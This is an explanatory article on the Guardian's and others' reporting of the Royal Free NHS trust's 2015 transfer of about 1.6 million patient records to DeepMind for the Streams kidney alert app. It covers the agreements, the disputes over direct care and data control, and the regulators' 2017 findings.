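# The Guardian's reporting on Google DeepMind and the Royal Free NHS data deal

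## DeepMind, AlphaGo and the launch of Streams, to early 2016

In November 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, began passing the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence company. DeepMind was using them to build Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Neither the trust nor the company told the patients. A dispute followed over whether the transfer was lawful, and two official watchdogs, the Information Commissioner and the National Data Guardian, looked into it.

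Journalists made most of the story public. The Guardian, a London daily with technology and health reporters, covered the project from its launch on 24 February 2016. New Scientist disclosed the scale of the data transfer that April, and Sky News later published a letter from the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of confidential health records in England.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. Samuel Gibbs reported the sale for the Guardian under a headline that gave the price as £400m. CBMM (2014), a research centre at MIT, linked to the article that week in a note congratulating Hassabis.

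### AlphaGo

DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when a paper in Nature described the method. AlphaGo had learned from the games of human experts and then from millions of games against itself, according to Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*. Between 9 and 15 March, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, by four games to one in Seoul.

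DeepMind launched Streams in the six weeks between the Nature paper and the Seoul match, and press coverage linked it to AlphaGo. A Next Web reporter was at DeepMind's office for a preview of the match when they were tipped off that a health announcement would follow (*Google's first DeepMind AI health project is missing something*, 2016). VentureBeat's *Google's DeepMind AI group unveils health care ambitions* used the Go win to introduce the new health division.

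The British Go Association's dated list, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, includes about twenty items from the Guardian and its Sunday sister, the Observer, between late January and mid-March. Judging by their titles, most are match reports, but a few suggest unease about artificial intelligence. A piece about "the superhero of artificial intelligence" on 16 February asked whether "this genius" could keep it in check, and an Observer comment piece of 13 March called for "a new set of ethics". On 15 March, the day the match ended, the Guardian ran "The NHS is a much bigger challenge for DeepMind than Go". The headlines that spring suggest worry about the technology itself, while the later controversy over Streams, an app that used no machine learning, was about medical records.

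### How Streams worked

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is common in hospitals and easy to miss. *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017) puts it at up to 15% of British hospital admissions and 20% of emergency ones. The team included DeepMind and Royal Free staff, so the paper is a good guide to how the app worked but a less independent source on its merits. Estimates link AKI to some 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), a group of outside reviewers that DeepMind set up and funded, explained that the condition has no symptoms in its early stages. Doctors find it mainly by measuring creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood and that builds up when they work less well.

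Hospitals once had their own rules for how large a rise in creatinine counted as acute kidney injury (AKI). On 9 June 2014, NHS England's *Patient safety alert on standardising the early identification of Acute Kidney Injury* (2014) recommended a single national algorithm. The algorithm is a formula that involves no machine learning. It compares a new creatinine result with the same patient's earlier results and reports AKI at stage 1, 2 or 3 if the rise is large and quick enough. The Renal Association's *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance* defines stage 3, the most severe, as a result more than three times the patient's baseline, or one that is both more than one and a half times baseline and above 354 micromoles per litre. A patient with a baseline of 80 therefore reaches stage 3 above 240. A patient with long-standing kidney disease and a baseline of 200 reaches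 it at 355, which is less than double.

The Royal Free's laboratory system already calculated which results were suspicious and flagged them, but it stored the flags in a database where somebody had to find them. Connell and colleagues described how doctors without kidney training usually went through the day's results in a batch at the end of the day, when a result might be hours old. To check sooner, they had to log in repeatedly, because nobody knew when a result would be ready. Kidney specialists saw a patient only if the ward team phoned or paged them, and they kept track of these requests on paper.

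Streams shortened that chain. The hospital's systems sent each creatinine result to servers that DeepMind ran, where software applied the national algorithm. When a result met the threshold, the software sent a notification with the patient's name and ward straight to a specialist's iPhone. The specialist could then view a graph of the patient's kidney function over time, along with other blood tests and relevant medical history, and decide whether to go to the bedside.

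The trust's main reason for sending so many records was to give clinicians patients' medical histories. The national algorithm needs only one year of past creatinine results. Royal Free London's *Request for information* (2016), a letter to the National Data Guardian, argued that clinicians need more than that to judge an alert, such as a record of four earlier kidney injuries in three years, signs of kidney stones, or an old transplant. This is a sound clinical reason for a doctor to see the history of a patient who triggers an alert. It is harder to say whether it also justifies holding the history of people who never trigger one.

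Royal Free London's *New app helping improve patient care*, hospital publicity from the app's first months of regular use in 2017, describes the case of a 38-year-old woman who developed sepsis in labour, which damaged her kidneys. Streams detected the change in her blood test and alerted a kidney specialist, who advised on her treatment. The app was then flagging an average of 11 patients a day at the Royal Free Hospital.

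Streams was still a prototype at its launch in February 2016. The trust had tested it twice with live patient data, on 14–16 December 2015 and 6–12 February 2016. A trust spokesman later told the technology site TechCrunch that no more than six clinicians had used it in any one test.

### Why an AI company built an app without AI

DeepMind was open about the absence of AI, telling The Next Web that "to date, no machine learning has been involved in these projects". Its launch FAQ, quoted at the time in Jonah Comstock's *Google's UK AI subsidiary DeepMind partners with NHS to develop medical apps*, added that it was "too early to determine where AI could be applied here".

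Dominic King (2017) gave the fuller explanation almost two years later in *Why doesn't Streams use AI?*, a post on DeepMind's site. King had co-developed Hark, a task-management app for hospital staff that DeepMind took on alongside Streams. According to King, Royal Free clinicians first came to the company to ask whether AI could improve care for patients at risk of AKI. The national algorithm raises false alarms for people with chronic kidney disease and does not account for a patient's age. In 2015 DeepMind applied for ethical approval to research a better one using de-identified records. But the clinicians persuaded the team that a better algorithm would do little good while its results appeared on a shared computer and doctors contacted one another by pager. DeepMind also chose to build the app and not pursue the research because doing both would have meant splitting its small staff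 in two, to keep the named records for Streams apart from the de-identified ones for research.

Most of this is plausible and matches what the company said at launch. But King dates the decision against parallel AI research to 2015, while in July 2016 the trust told the National Data Guardian that the AKI research project was "awaiting further approvals". In both accounts, no AI work had started, but they differ on whether anyone had dropped the idea.

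King's post doesn't fully explain why the hospital needed DeepMind when the NHS supplied the algorithm and an outside studio, ustwo, helped to design the app. Critics had noticed this gap early on. King comes closest to an answer in calling Streams "an essential first step" towards AI in hospitals. An AI-generated alert is useless if it cannot reach a doctor. Suleyman gave a similar reason in the review panel's report. He said DeepMind had looked at food distribution, transport and drones before it settled on health care, and that it began with AKI partly because the lessons would apply to other conditions.

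### Direct care, consent and control

Whether anyone needed to ask the patients' permission depends on four terms, which a hip replacement can illustrate. After the operation, the surgeon tells the ward nurse which drugs the patient has had and what to watch for. The nurse needs this information to look after her, so sharing it is part of the patient's *direct care*, which means preventing, investigating or treating illness in an identified individual. Nobody asks the patient to sign a form first. She gives *implied consent*, because any patient would expect the surgeon and the nurse to talk. The hospital decides why it keeps her notes and how it uses them, which makes it the *data controller*, with the main legal responsibility for them. If it pays a software firm to store the notes, and the firm acts only on the hospital's instructions, the firm is a *data processor*.

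According to Julia Powles and Hal Hodson's *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), the most detailed independent study of the deal, the standard example of direct care in NHS guidance is a surgeon handing a patient over to a nurse. Hodson had broken the story for New Scientist, so the study is partly a participant's account, though it is heavily documented. Outside direct care, the rules are much stricter. A hospital must generally get each patient's explicit consent or go through a formal approval process before giving identifiable records to a third party.

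The trust and DeepMind classed Streams as direct care because clinicians would use the app to treat patients. They held that consent was therefore implied, and that the trust was the data controller and DeepMind its processor. Suleyman called the arrangement "entirely standard and entirely conventional" in ITPro's *DeepMind's co-founder says access to NHS data is essential*.

Powles and Hodson accept that this argument holds for a patient whose blood test sets off an alert. They object to its use for everyone else in the data, including people who never had the blood test, had left the hospital for good, or had died. The trust replied that any patient might come back, and that a doctor without the old records might then do avoidable harm. This reply has no natural limit. By the same reasoning, DeepMind could hold the records of every NHS patient, since any of them might one day arrive at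 the Royal Free with failing kidneys. Powles and Hodson also doubted that DeepMind was merely a processor, because it decided so much for itself about how to structure and prepare the data. The Information Commissioner and the National Data Guardian were looking into the deal by the summer of 2016 and reached their findings in 2017.

### The Guardian's launch report

Sarah Boseley and Paul Lewis reported the launch for the Guardian that day in "Smart care: how Google DeepMind is working with NHS hospitals". Powles and Hodson cite the article for two assurances from DeepMind. The first was that "for the moment there's no AI or machine learning", though the company did not rule out adding it later. The second was that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. Suleyman repeated this promise that July, but it came into question after Google absorbed the health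 team.

Citing the report, Comstock wrote that the same app could be adapted to warn of other urgent conditions, such as sepsis. medConfidential (2016), a group that campaigns for the privacy of health records, quoted the report's description of Hark, which would draw on the electronic record to give staff "a complete picture of the patient's condition and medical history".

A careful reader could have learned on 24 February that DeepMind was working with named hospitals, that its apps would use patient records, that kidney injury was probably only the start, and that AI might come later. In its launch statement, DeepMind (2016) promised to work on open technology "while absolutely protecting the confidentiality of patient data". The company also named nine unpaid reviewers, including the editor of The Lancet, to inspect its legal agreements and publish their findings. The reviewers first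 met in June.

DeepMind's launch statement did not give the number of patients or describe the records. When medConfidential reviewed the public record that May, it found no evidence that anyone had mentioned bulk historical data at the time of the launch. Both assurances in the Guardian's report were about what DeepMind would not do with the data, and neither indicated how much it held. DeepMind had by then been receiving records for fourteen weeks, under an agreement from the previous September that covered more than five years of admissions across the trust, including those for broken bones. A reader who knew the national algorithm might have guessed that the data was a year of creatinine results for patients who had had the test.

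The trust's board knew more about the direction of the project than the public did. At its meeting that same day, the chief executive reported on a memorandum of understanding with DeepMind to develop "transformational analytics and artificial intelligence healthcare products", building on the kidney app. The trust published the minutes of that meeting in April 2016. The memorandum is consistent with the statement that "for the moment there's no AI", but knowing about it would have changed how people read that statement.

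## What the agreement allowed and how it became public, 2015–2016

The Royal Free and Google had signed the contract behind Streams almost five months before the launch, and neither had published it. Powles and Hodson later reconstructed the sequence of events from the documents and freedom of information requests. The trust provided the date of the first live test.

| Date | Event | Days from the first transfer |
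|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Royal Free clinicians approach DeepMind | about four months before |
| 29 September 2015 | The trust and Google UK sign the information sharing agreement | 50 before |
| 8 October 2015 | Work starts on a privacy impact assessment | 41 before |
| 18 November 2015 | Patient records begin to flow | 0 |
| 14 December 2015 | Clinicians begin the first live test | 26 after |
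| 28 January 2016 | The trust and DeepMind sign a memorandum of understanding | 71 after |
| 24 February 2016 | Public launch of Streams | 98 after |
| 29 April 2016 | New Scientist discloses the scale of the transfer | 163 after |

The public learned how much data DeepMind held seven months after the signing and more than five months after the first records moved. Companies often build prototypes in private, which partly explains the lack of disclosure in the fourteen weeks between the first transfer and the launch. The further nine-week delay is harder to excuse, because by then DeepMind and the trust were describing the project to reporters without disclosing the size of the transfer.

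### The wording of the agreement

Suleyman signed the eight-page agreement for Google UK Limited, and Subir Mondal, the head of information governance, signed for the trust. It covered kidney alerts, which the public heard about in February, but it also allowed DeepMind to build tools for detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It described a platform called Patient Rescue that would give hospitals "analytics as a service". Powles and Hodson point out that no other wording limited the purpose, so the agreement would have allowed DeepMind to build software for any illness.

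The data was just as broad. DeepMind was to receive records of every admission, discharge and transfer at the trust's hospitals going back more than five years, to 2010, and the results of every blood test from the previous five years. In a timeline it compiled that May, medConfidential did not object to a live feed of current test results, since doctors need those to treat patients, but it questioned the bulk records of inpatient stays, critical care and emergency visits.

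The agreement's stated reason for including five years of data was "to aid service evaluation and audit of the new product". The trust later justified it by saying that doctors need a patient's history to judge an alert. The clinical reason is better, but the parties had not written it down.

The agreement had no clause permitting or forbidding the use of artificial intelligence. In May 2016 a trust spokesman told TechCrunch that the agreement made it impossible for DeepMind to apply AI to the data, but Powles and Hodson found no such restriction. A weaker claim would have been correct, because research on identifiable records would have needed official approval whatever the contract allowed.

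MedCity News' *Google AI unit has access to sensitive parts of UK patient records* (2016), which summarised New Scientist's article, listed three limits in the agreement: Google could not use the data elsewhere in its business, a third party would store it in the UK, and DeepMind had to delete its copy when the agreement expired in September 2017. Powles and Hodson still found almost no legal basis for DeepMind's promise never to link the records with Google accounts. Both can be true, because a ban on using hospital data elsewhere in Google doesn't stop anyone from bringing Google's data into the hospital project.

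Powles and Hodson complain that outsiders had only DeepMind's word that it used the records solely to build Streams. They offer no evidence that it did anything else with them, and nothing described here is evidence of that either.

### Checks made and not made

The partners put the transfer through one outside check, the NHS information governance toolkit, which was largely a self-assessment by DeepMind. NHS Digital, which ran the toolkit, reviewed the answers in December 2015, after records had begun to move, and later visited the data centre. It checked that the servers were secure, but its role did not include judging whether the records should be on them.

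The privacy impact assessment began nine days after the parties signed the agreement. According to Powles and Hodson, it did not address the deal's two main privacy problems, which were the historical records and the patients who would never have the blood test.

Nobody consulted the Information Commissioner before the transfer, or approached the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, before clinicians tried the app on live data. Powles and Hodson say the law required the app to be registered first. DeepMind and the trust told TechCrunch that they had not needed prior approval because they had run small "user tests", not a clinical trial. The MHRA said it had been in contact with Google since 4 May. The third test ran from 9 to 11 May, and the partners then did not use Streams again until they had registered it.

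The partners sought no research approval for Streams because they did not regard it as research. On 10 November 2015, eight days before the transfer of records for Streams began, DeepMind took a first step towards ethical approval for its planned AI study, but that step could not have authorised the transfer. In March 2016 the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, agreed with the partners on one narrow point when it advised that measuring how well the care given after an alert worked was "service evaluation".

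### New Scientist's disclosure

Hal Hodson's article, "Revealed: Google AI has access to huge haul of NHS patient data", appeared in New Scientist on 29 April 2016. The magazine had obtained the agreement under freedom of information law and published it with the article. Hodson reported that the records would show who was HIV-positive and include details of drug overdoses and abortions. The figure of 1.6 million counts the patients the three hospitals saw in a year, but the agreement covered records going back five years, so the true total was uncertain.

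Google replied on 2 May through a spokesperson, who told MedCity News that DeepMind had made "all this public" on its website two months earlier, and that Patient Rescue was only an old name for Streams. The explanation of the name is plausible, as the project had at least one other early name, Waking. But the launch statement had left out too much for the claim of earlier disclosure to be plausible.

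Some of the follow-up coverage claimed more than the agreement showed. MedCity News wrote that Google "was doing far more in predictive analytics", but the agreement showed only that Google was allowed to. The BBC's first headline said that the records were for research. According to medConfidential, Professor Hugh Montgomery made the first public correction when he said on BBC Radio 4 on 4 May that the project was direct care. That explained why there was no research approval, but it raised the question of why direct care needed the records of people who might never come back.

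The trust added to the confusion when its spokesperson told The Independent that "absolutely no patient-identifiable data" went to DeepMind and that only the clinician's device decrypted the information. Eerke Boiten of KirCCS, a cyber security research centre at the University of Kent, wrote on 5 May that the trust had been wrong about identifiable data and had since corrected itself. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a record, but anyone with the key can still read it, and software that sends a patient's name to a doctor needs access to that name.

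In June, New Scientist obtained a second document, the memorandum of 28 January 2016. The trust's published minutes had mentioned the nine-page memorandum but not its contents. It was not legally binding. Business Insider's *Google hopes to apply machine learning to NHS data within 5 years* quoted DeepMind's hope of gaining "data for machine learning research under appropriate regulatory and ethical approvals". The partners also listed areas to work on together, including medical images, bed management, predicting death or readmission, and reading heart traces in labour. The trust expected "reputational gain" from the alliance.

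The memorandum did not authorize any of this work, and it made AI research conditional on approval. But DeepMind and the trust did have a larger plan, as some people suspected. They had signed the memorandum four weeks before a launch at which they spoke almost entirely about kidney care and phones.

### The Guardian's coverage in May and June

Ben Quinn reported the story for the Guardian on 4 May, the same day it appeared on the Daily Mail's front page. LSE's *Google's access to healthcare data* (2016), a short blog post summarising the Guardian's reporting, included the 1.6 million figure, the purpose of the alerts and an assurance that the data was encrypted.

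The Guardian also published the trust's defence. eve.gd's *On neural networks and health data privacy* (2016) reproduces a complaint that a Royal Free patient sent to the trust that day, withdrawing consent. The patient was "extremely unhappy" with a spokesperson's statement in the newspaper that the deal was the standard NHS agreement, the same as 1,500 others with outside organisations. Powles and Hodson report that about 1,500 outside bodies had completed the toolkit. If this was the source of the spokesperson's figure, it counted organisations that had filled in the same security form, which is little indication of how much data each received.

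On 6 May, Alex Hern reported DeepMind's reply at greater length under the headline "DeepMind has best privacy infrastructure for handling NHS data, says co-founder". Suleyman told the paper that "as Googlers" his team had the best infrastructure in the world for sensitive data, and that DeepMind had scored 100% on the toolkit. IBTimes UK repeated the infrastructure claim in *Google DeepMind co-founder attempts to soothe privacy concerns amid NHS data-sharing controversy*.

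medConfidential called the article a "smokescreen", since nobody had doubted that Google could keep data safe, and pointed out that DeepMind had reported the score itself. That is a fair criticism of Suleyman's answer. It is less fair to the newspaper, whose headline attributed the claim to him. On 9 May the Guardian removed from one of the quotations an incorrect statement that the NHS data body approves data-sharing agreements. medConfidential's *Google DeepMind unlawfully copied the medical records of 1.6 million NHS patients* notes a further update on 25 July.

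Suleyman's boast was also hard to reconcile with the promise to keep the records away from Google. The trust later told the National Data Guardian that Streams ran on rented space in a separate London data centre, under a contract that Google UK had signed for DeepMind.

The Guardian's opinion pages were more critical. On 4 May the paper published a comment piece by Randeep Ramesh, "Google's DeepMind shouldn't suck up our NHS records in secret". The next day it published "Google's NHS deal does not bode well for the future of data-sharing" by Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher. Lawrence had worked out some of the argument in a blog post, *Data Analysis, NHS and Industrial Partners* (2016), where he wrote that he had no particular issue with DeepMind but that not every company was like it. Powles and Hodson cite Lawrence's Guardian article in arguing that patients shouldn't first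 hear about such deals from a front-page scandal.

Lawrence's second article, "Data trusts could allay our privacy fears", followed on 3 June. He had set out the idea five days earlier in *Data Trusts* (2016). Trustees would negotiate with companies on behalf of many people who individually have no power to bargain over terms and conditions. At the Royal Free, such a body could have read the agreement on patients' behalf before anyone signed it.

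The Guardian added little to the known facts. According to medConfidential's timeline, New Scientist revealed the agreement and raised the early questions about regulators, and TechCrunch reported the details of the user tests. The Guardian got Suleyman and the trust to defend the deal on the record, and one of its contributors, Lawrence, proposed a remedy.

### The case for the transfer

Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, wrote to the trust on 12 May 2016, spoke to its chief executive on 17 May and met both partners on 26 May, according to the National Data Guardian's *Freedom of Information Request* (2017). In *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel* (2016), she then listed eleven points for the trust to confirm and asked three further questions. Stephen Powis, the trust's medical director, replied on 1 July with answers prepared jointly with DeepMind. His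 reply was the fullest defence of the deal that year, but Caldicott's office did not release it until a year later.

Royal Free London defended the direct care label by contrasting Streams with systems that search records for trends across a population. At any moment the app showed a clinician only the records of a patient under that clinician's care, and the rest stayed in storage, as in any hospital system. Powis wrote that the existing NHS systems could not have supported the app, so DeepMind had to build a separate data store. The historical records were for doctors to read, and DeepMind did not use them to improve the app or develop algorithms. Any later research would use anonymised or pseudonymised data.

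Caldicott had also asked who controlled the data, because the contract published in the press looked like an agreement between two data controllers. Powis replied that DeepMind was a processor, and that the partners had drafted the agreement with the Data Protection Act and the Information Commissioner's guidance in mind. medConfidential attributed the confusion to somebody having pasted the text together from several other documents.

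Powis described the three tests as small checks of the wireless connection, the app's usability and the accuracy of what it displayed. Clinicians did not rely on the app for care. He added that NHS safety rules require a hospital to try a new system on live data before putting it into service. That requirement justifies using some real records, but it hardly justifies using five years of records from three hospitals.

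DeepMind and the trust had already made their medical argument in public. In Business Insider's *Google's DeepMind tried to justify why it has access*, DeepMind said that acute kidney injury is hard to predict and can affect a fit 25-year-old with appendicitis as well as an 80-year-old with a broken hip. The trust said that the vast majority of inpatients have a blood test and that at least one in six could develop the condition. Streams needed names, dates of birth and NHS numbers so that doctors could be sure they had the right patient. A spokesman said it was "nonsense" to suggest that such a system should hold data only on people currently being treated.

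Much of this is persuasive. An alert without a name is useless, and a hospital can't know in advance whose kidneys will fail. But the letter does not address Powles and Hodson's suggestion that DeepMind could have fetched a patient's history only once that patient had the blood test. They wrote that if the hospital's computers couldn't do that, the hospital ought to fix them. The trust's claim that the whole transfer was necessary depends on whether selective fetching was feasible in 2015, and Powis gave no technical reason why it wasn't.

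The letter also corrected two impressions Caldicott had taken from the meeting. She thought outpatient and GP data might come later, but the prototype already used blood results from both. She also thought the data stayed encrypted until it reached the clinician's phone, as the trust had told The Independent, but DeepMind's software decrypted it on the server to generate the alert. Patients had little chance of getting these points right if an official adviser could still be misinformed about them after meeting both partners. More than seven months after the first transfer, Powis wrote that the trust was still "looking into the best way of informing patients".

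### The contract of November 2016

On 10 November 2016 the trust ended its agreement with Google UK and signed a five-year contract with DeepMind. The partners announced the contract on 22 November and published the main documents with some redactions. DeepMind's staff, its nine reviewers and the trust could all inspect a log of every access to patient data. In *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology*, Suleyman (2016) also promised a system that would let the hospital verify who had looked at a record, when and why. DeepMind had by now registered Streams as a medical device. It had called this unnecessary during testing, according to Silicon UK's *NHS Royal Free London Signs Five-Year Deal With Google's DeepMind*.

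The data transfer hardly changed under the new agreement. Royal Free London's *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership* (2016) stated that DeepMind would process similar types of data, including identifiable historical records, for the same number of patients. Royal Free London's *Key Q&A for media*, a confidential briefing for the press office, estimated "around 2 million records", many containing only a single blood test. It mentioned one small addition, data showing which patients were on dialysis, so that the app would not raise false alarms about them. DeepMind could now keep the data until 2021, whereas the old agreement had required deletion in September 2017.

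The contract also made the wider ambitions public. Streams would extend to sepsis and organ failure and add messaging and task management, and Suleyman wrote that "the first AI-enabled tools" could run on the same infrastructure. The new terms addressed the complaints about secrecy and vague drafting, but not the objection to the amount of data. DeepMind (2017) later conceded that the first agreement "could have been much more detailed".

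A year after the record transfers began, the trust finally gave patients some notice, producing leaflets, posters and banners for its hospitals. On 25 November Powis sent Caldicott the new contract and asked when she expected to finish her inquiries.

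## The regulators' findings and the dispute over them, 2017–2018

Caldicott sent the trust her conclusion in a letter on 20 February 2017, which became public when Sky News published it on 15 May. Powles and Hodson published their study of the deal on 16 March, and the Information Commissioner ruled on 3 July. All of them rejected the claim that direct care justified the transfer, but for different reasons. Powles and Hodson objected that most of the patients would never need the app, while Caldicott and the Commissioner objected that the hospital had only been testing it. The difference mattered in practice because the records were kept after the tests ended.

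### The five-sixths argument

The trust had said that AKI affects "more than one in six in-patients". Powles and Hodson reasoned that if DeepMind used the records only to monitor and treat AKI, as many as five sixths of patients had no direct care relationship with the company. By that reasoning, DeepMind needed some other legal ground to hold the records of about 1.3 million of the 1.6 million people.

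The figure is rough and could be wrong in either direction. The trust's fraction was for in-patients, but the records covered people who had come to the hospitals for treatment over the previous five years. Those who never stayed overnight are presumably less likely to develop AKI, which would make the share who never needed the app larger. But monitoring a patient also counts as care, and since most in-patients have a blood test, Streams would check far more people than it raised alerts about. Powles and Hodson acknowledged that monitoring blurred the boundary and called the quantity "very unclear". Later in the same paper, they wrote without caveat that the app would "only conceivably be used in the treatment of one sixth" of the patients.

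Their argument does not depend on the fraction, since nobody can monitor the kidneys of a patient who has died. They classed the use of such records as indirect care, which needs either consent or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. They admitted that even such approval was poorly suited to copying a whole hospital's records to serve some of its patients. They suggested a better model, Connecting Care, a shared record system that hospitals around Bristol set up in 2015. Its organisers first wrote to everyone in the area to explain who would handle the data and let them opt out.

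DeepMind complained to the journal on 15 May 2017, the day Sky News published Caldicott's letter. Almost a year later, the journal's editor printed the complaint in full in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018). In it, Dominic King and five colleagues listed 37 "factual inaccuracies and unevidenced statements" and made ten complaints about style and sourcing, including that only 28 of the 102 references were academic. Kun rejected the complaints about sourcing.

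King and his colleagues argued that the five-sixths calculation was based on the wrong relationship. They wrote that direct care exists between a patient and a clinician, never between a patient and the company that stores the clinician's data. A GP surgery keeps the records of all its registered patients, including healthy ones, on a supplier's software. Like the trust, they argued that any past patient might return. They also defended sharing the records of broken bones, citing research in which 25% of elderly patients with a hip fracture developed AKI.

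They also rejected the proposal to fetch a patient's history only after the blood test, saying that it "would not be a clinically safe proposition". The Royal Free's kidney specialists had told DeepMind to load five years of records for everyone, because the history gave doctors useful context. That doesn't explain why it would be unsafe to fetch the history when the test result arrived.

In *Response to DeepMind*, Powles and Hodson (2018) agreed that hospitals should keep their old records, but objected to an outside company holding a copy before any patient's care required it. They argued that the comparison with a GP's record system was wrong because Streams was an alert app until DeepMind widened its purpose in November 2016. They also asked what the transfer had been for. DeepMind said it had built the app on simulated data. It had tested the app on a small scale, and clinicians did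 not start using it regularly until January 2017. For fourteen months, therefore, DeepMind held records on 1.6 million people and hardly used them for anyone's care. This is the strongest point in the exchange, and DeepMind did not answer it in its complaint.

Powles and Hodson had wrongly written that the law required DeepMind to register Streams as a medical device before testing it. In May 2017 the medical devices regulator told them, in answer to a freedom of information request, that it did not. They reported this in their reply and said they found it surprising. They were less convincing about a phrase in the original paper, DeepMind's "quite possibly unlawful processing and repurposing" of the data. They said it referred to Suleyman's plans, not to anything DeepMind had done, but many readers would have taken it as an accusation.

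### The National Data Guardian's letter

Caldicott had already told the Information Commissioner in October 2016 that clinicians had not yet used the app to provide direct care, and that implied consent was therefore "not an appropriate legal basis" for sharing the data (National Data Guardian, 2016). She also thought the trust had made too little effort to tell patients about the transfer or to let them object.

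She explained her reasoning in a letter of February 2017, quoted in ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*. She wrote that Streams was still in testing and "could not be relied upon for patient care", and that any help it gave patients during the tests was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer". Implied consent depends on what patients would reasonably expect, and she did not think they would expect their data to be used this way. A hip patient would expect her surgeon to brief the nurse, but not that the hospital would send her notes to a technology company to check whether an app displays them correctly.

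Powis had assured Caldicott that clinicians did not rely on the app during the tests. This was reassuring about safety, but it was also the main premise of the argument against the trust. If nobody's treatment depended on the app, the trust could hardly say that it had sent the records for treatment.

Caldicott's objection covered more patients than Powles and Hodson's, but a shorter period. It applied to everyone in the data, including anyone whose kidneys were failing during the December 2015 test. It covered only the testing of Streams, which the Royal Free had already been using in regular care for some weeks when she wrote.

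Caldicott was giving an opinion as an adviser, and the Commissioner was responsible for deciding whether anyone had broken the law. medConfidential ignored this distinction in a press release headed "Google DeepMind unlawfully copied the medical records of 1.6 million NHS patients". The group said Caldicott had made clear that DeepMind had no legal basis for its actions, and that the company now had to delete the data. In the passages it quoted, she rejected the one legal basis the trust had offered. She did not order deletion or say that DeepMind had acted unlawfully.

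### The Information Commissioner's ruling

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998 when it gave DeepMind the records to test the app. The ICO's press release, *Royal Free* (2017), quoted her as saying that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information, the same test that Caldicott used. A note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017), quoted Denham's letter to the trust and described how the trust had breached four of the Act's eight principles.

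| Principle | What the Commissioner found |
|---|---|
| 1. Process data fairly and lawfully | The trust was not open enough with patients and did not meet the legal conditions for using their records |
| 3. Hold no more data than the purpose needs | Using 1.6 million partial records was neither necessary nor proportionate |
| 6. Respect people's rights over their data | Patients did not have enough information about what the trust planned |
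| 7. Keep data secure, with a proper contract for any processor | The 2015 contract did too little to keep DeepMind to the minimum data and to limited purposes |

ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* quoted the Commissioner's letter on the first principle, in which she was "not satisfied" that the trust had "properly evidenced a condition for processing" that would remove the need for informed consent. She therefore found that the trust had failed to show a lawful basis, and did not have to prove that none could exist.

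The finding on the third principle was the most damaging to the trust's defence. Powis had argued that safety rules required tests on real data. The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, did not dispute that a hospital must test its software, but she found the amount of data excessive. Mishcon de Reya found this interesting because the Act does not explain whether "excessive" refers to the data held about each person or to the total, and Denham applied it to the total. She was also concerned that nobody had completed a privacy impact assessment before the project began.

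The trust had to sign an undertaking with four commitments. It would establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials, and set out how it would respect its duty of confidence to patients in those trials. It would also complete a privacy impact assessment that included steps to keep patients informed, and commission an audit of the trial and give the results to the Commissioner, who could publish them.

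An undertaking is not a statutory power, and this one did not require DeepMind to delete anything. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, another law firm's analysis, Streams could go on using the data while the trust made the changes. The Commissioner was asking the trust to establish the legal basis for a system its doctors were already using. She may have let it keep running because turning it off would have stopped alerts for patients with failing kidneys.

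She could have fined the trust up to £500,000. Mishcon de Reya thought one might have expected a fine close to the maximum, given the sensitivity of the records and the number of people affected. There was no fine, and A&O Shearman explained that one required a breach of a kind likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and that it was hard to see how this one qualified. No outsider had seen the records, and no patient had suffered harm from the tests. Some patients were certainly upset to learn of the transfer, but a fine would have required showing that their distress was substantial.

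### Why the ruling fell on the hospital

Under the 1998 Act, the data controller had the duty to follow the principles. Denham accepted that the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind its processor, so she could not find DeepMind in breach of them. A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement "a red herring", arguing that most of the failings would have been the same if the hospital had built and tested the app itself. That is true of the failings on consent, openness and the amount of data used in the tests, but not of those on the contract, which a hospital working alone would not have needed.

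Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was a joint controller, which would have made it liable as well. They relied on the Commissioner's own guidance, which gives the example of a car rental firm that hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm decides the overall purpose, but the tracking company is more than a processor because it uses its own secret methods to choose what data to collect and how to analyse it. Powles and Hodson argued that DeepMind similarly decided how to store, structure and format the hospital's data, using expertise the hospital did not have.

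The comparison only partly works. Streams ran a public NHS formula, with no secret analysis, and DeepMind said the hospital's specialists had chosen the data. King and his colleagues pointed out that the same guidance lets a processor choose the computer systems, storage and security. The controller has to decide what to collect, about whom, for what purpose and for how long. Powles and Hodson had said there was no written evidence that the processor was restricted to the controller's instructions. King and his colleagues corrected this by quoting a clause of the 2015 agreement under which the processor would "act in accordance with the Data Controller's instructions".

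But DeepMind's promise to follow the trust's instructions meant little if the trust gave none. Powles and Hodson asked the trust for the instructions it had sent DeepMind, and in August 2017 it could produce only the original, loosely worded agreement. The trust also could not answer their questions about the size and details of the dataset. Caldicott had also told the Commissioner about her doubts over who controlled the data.

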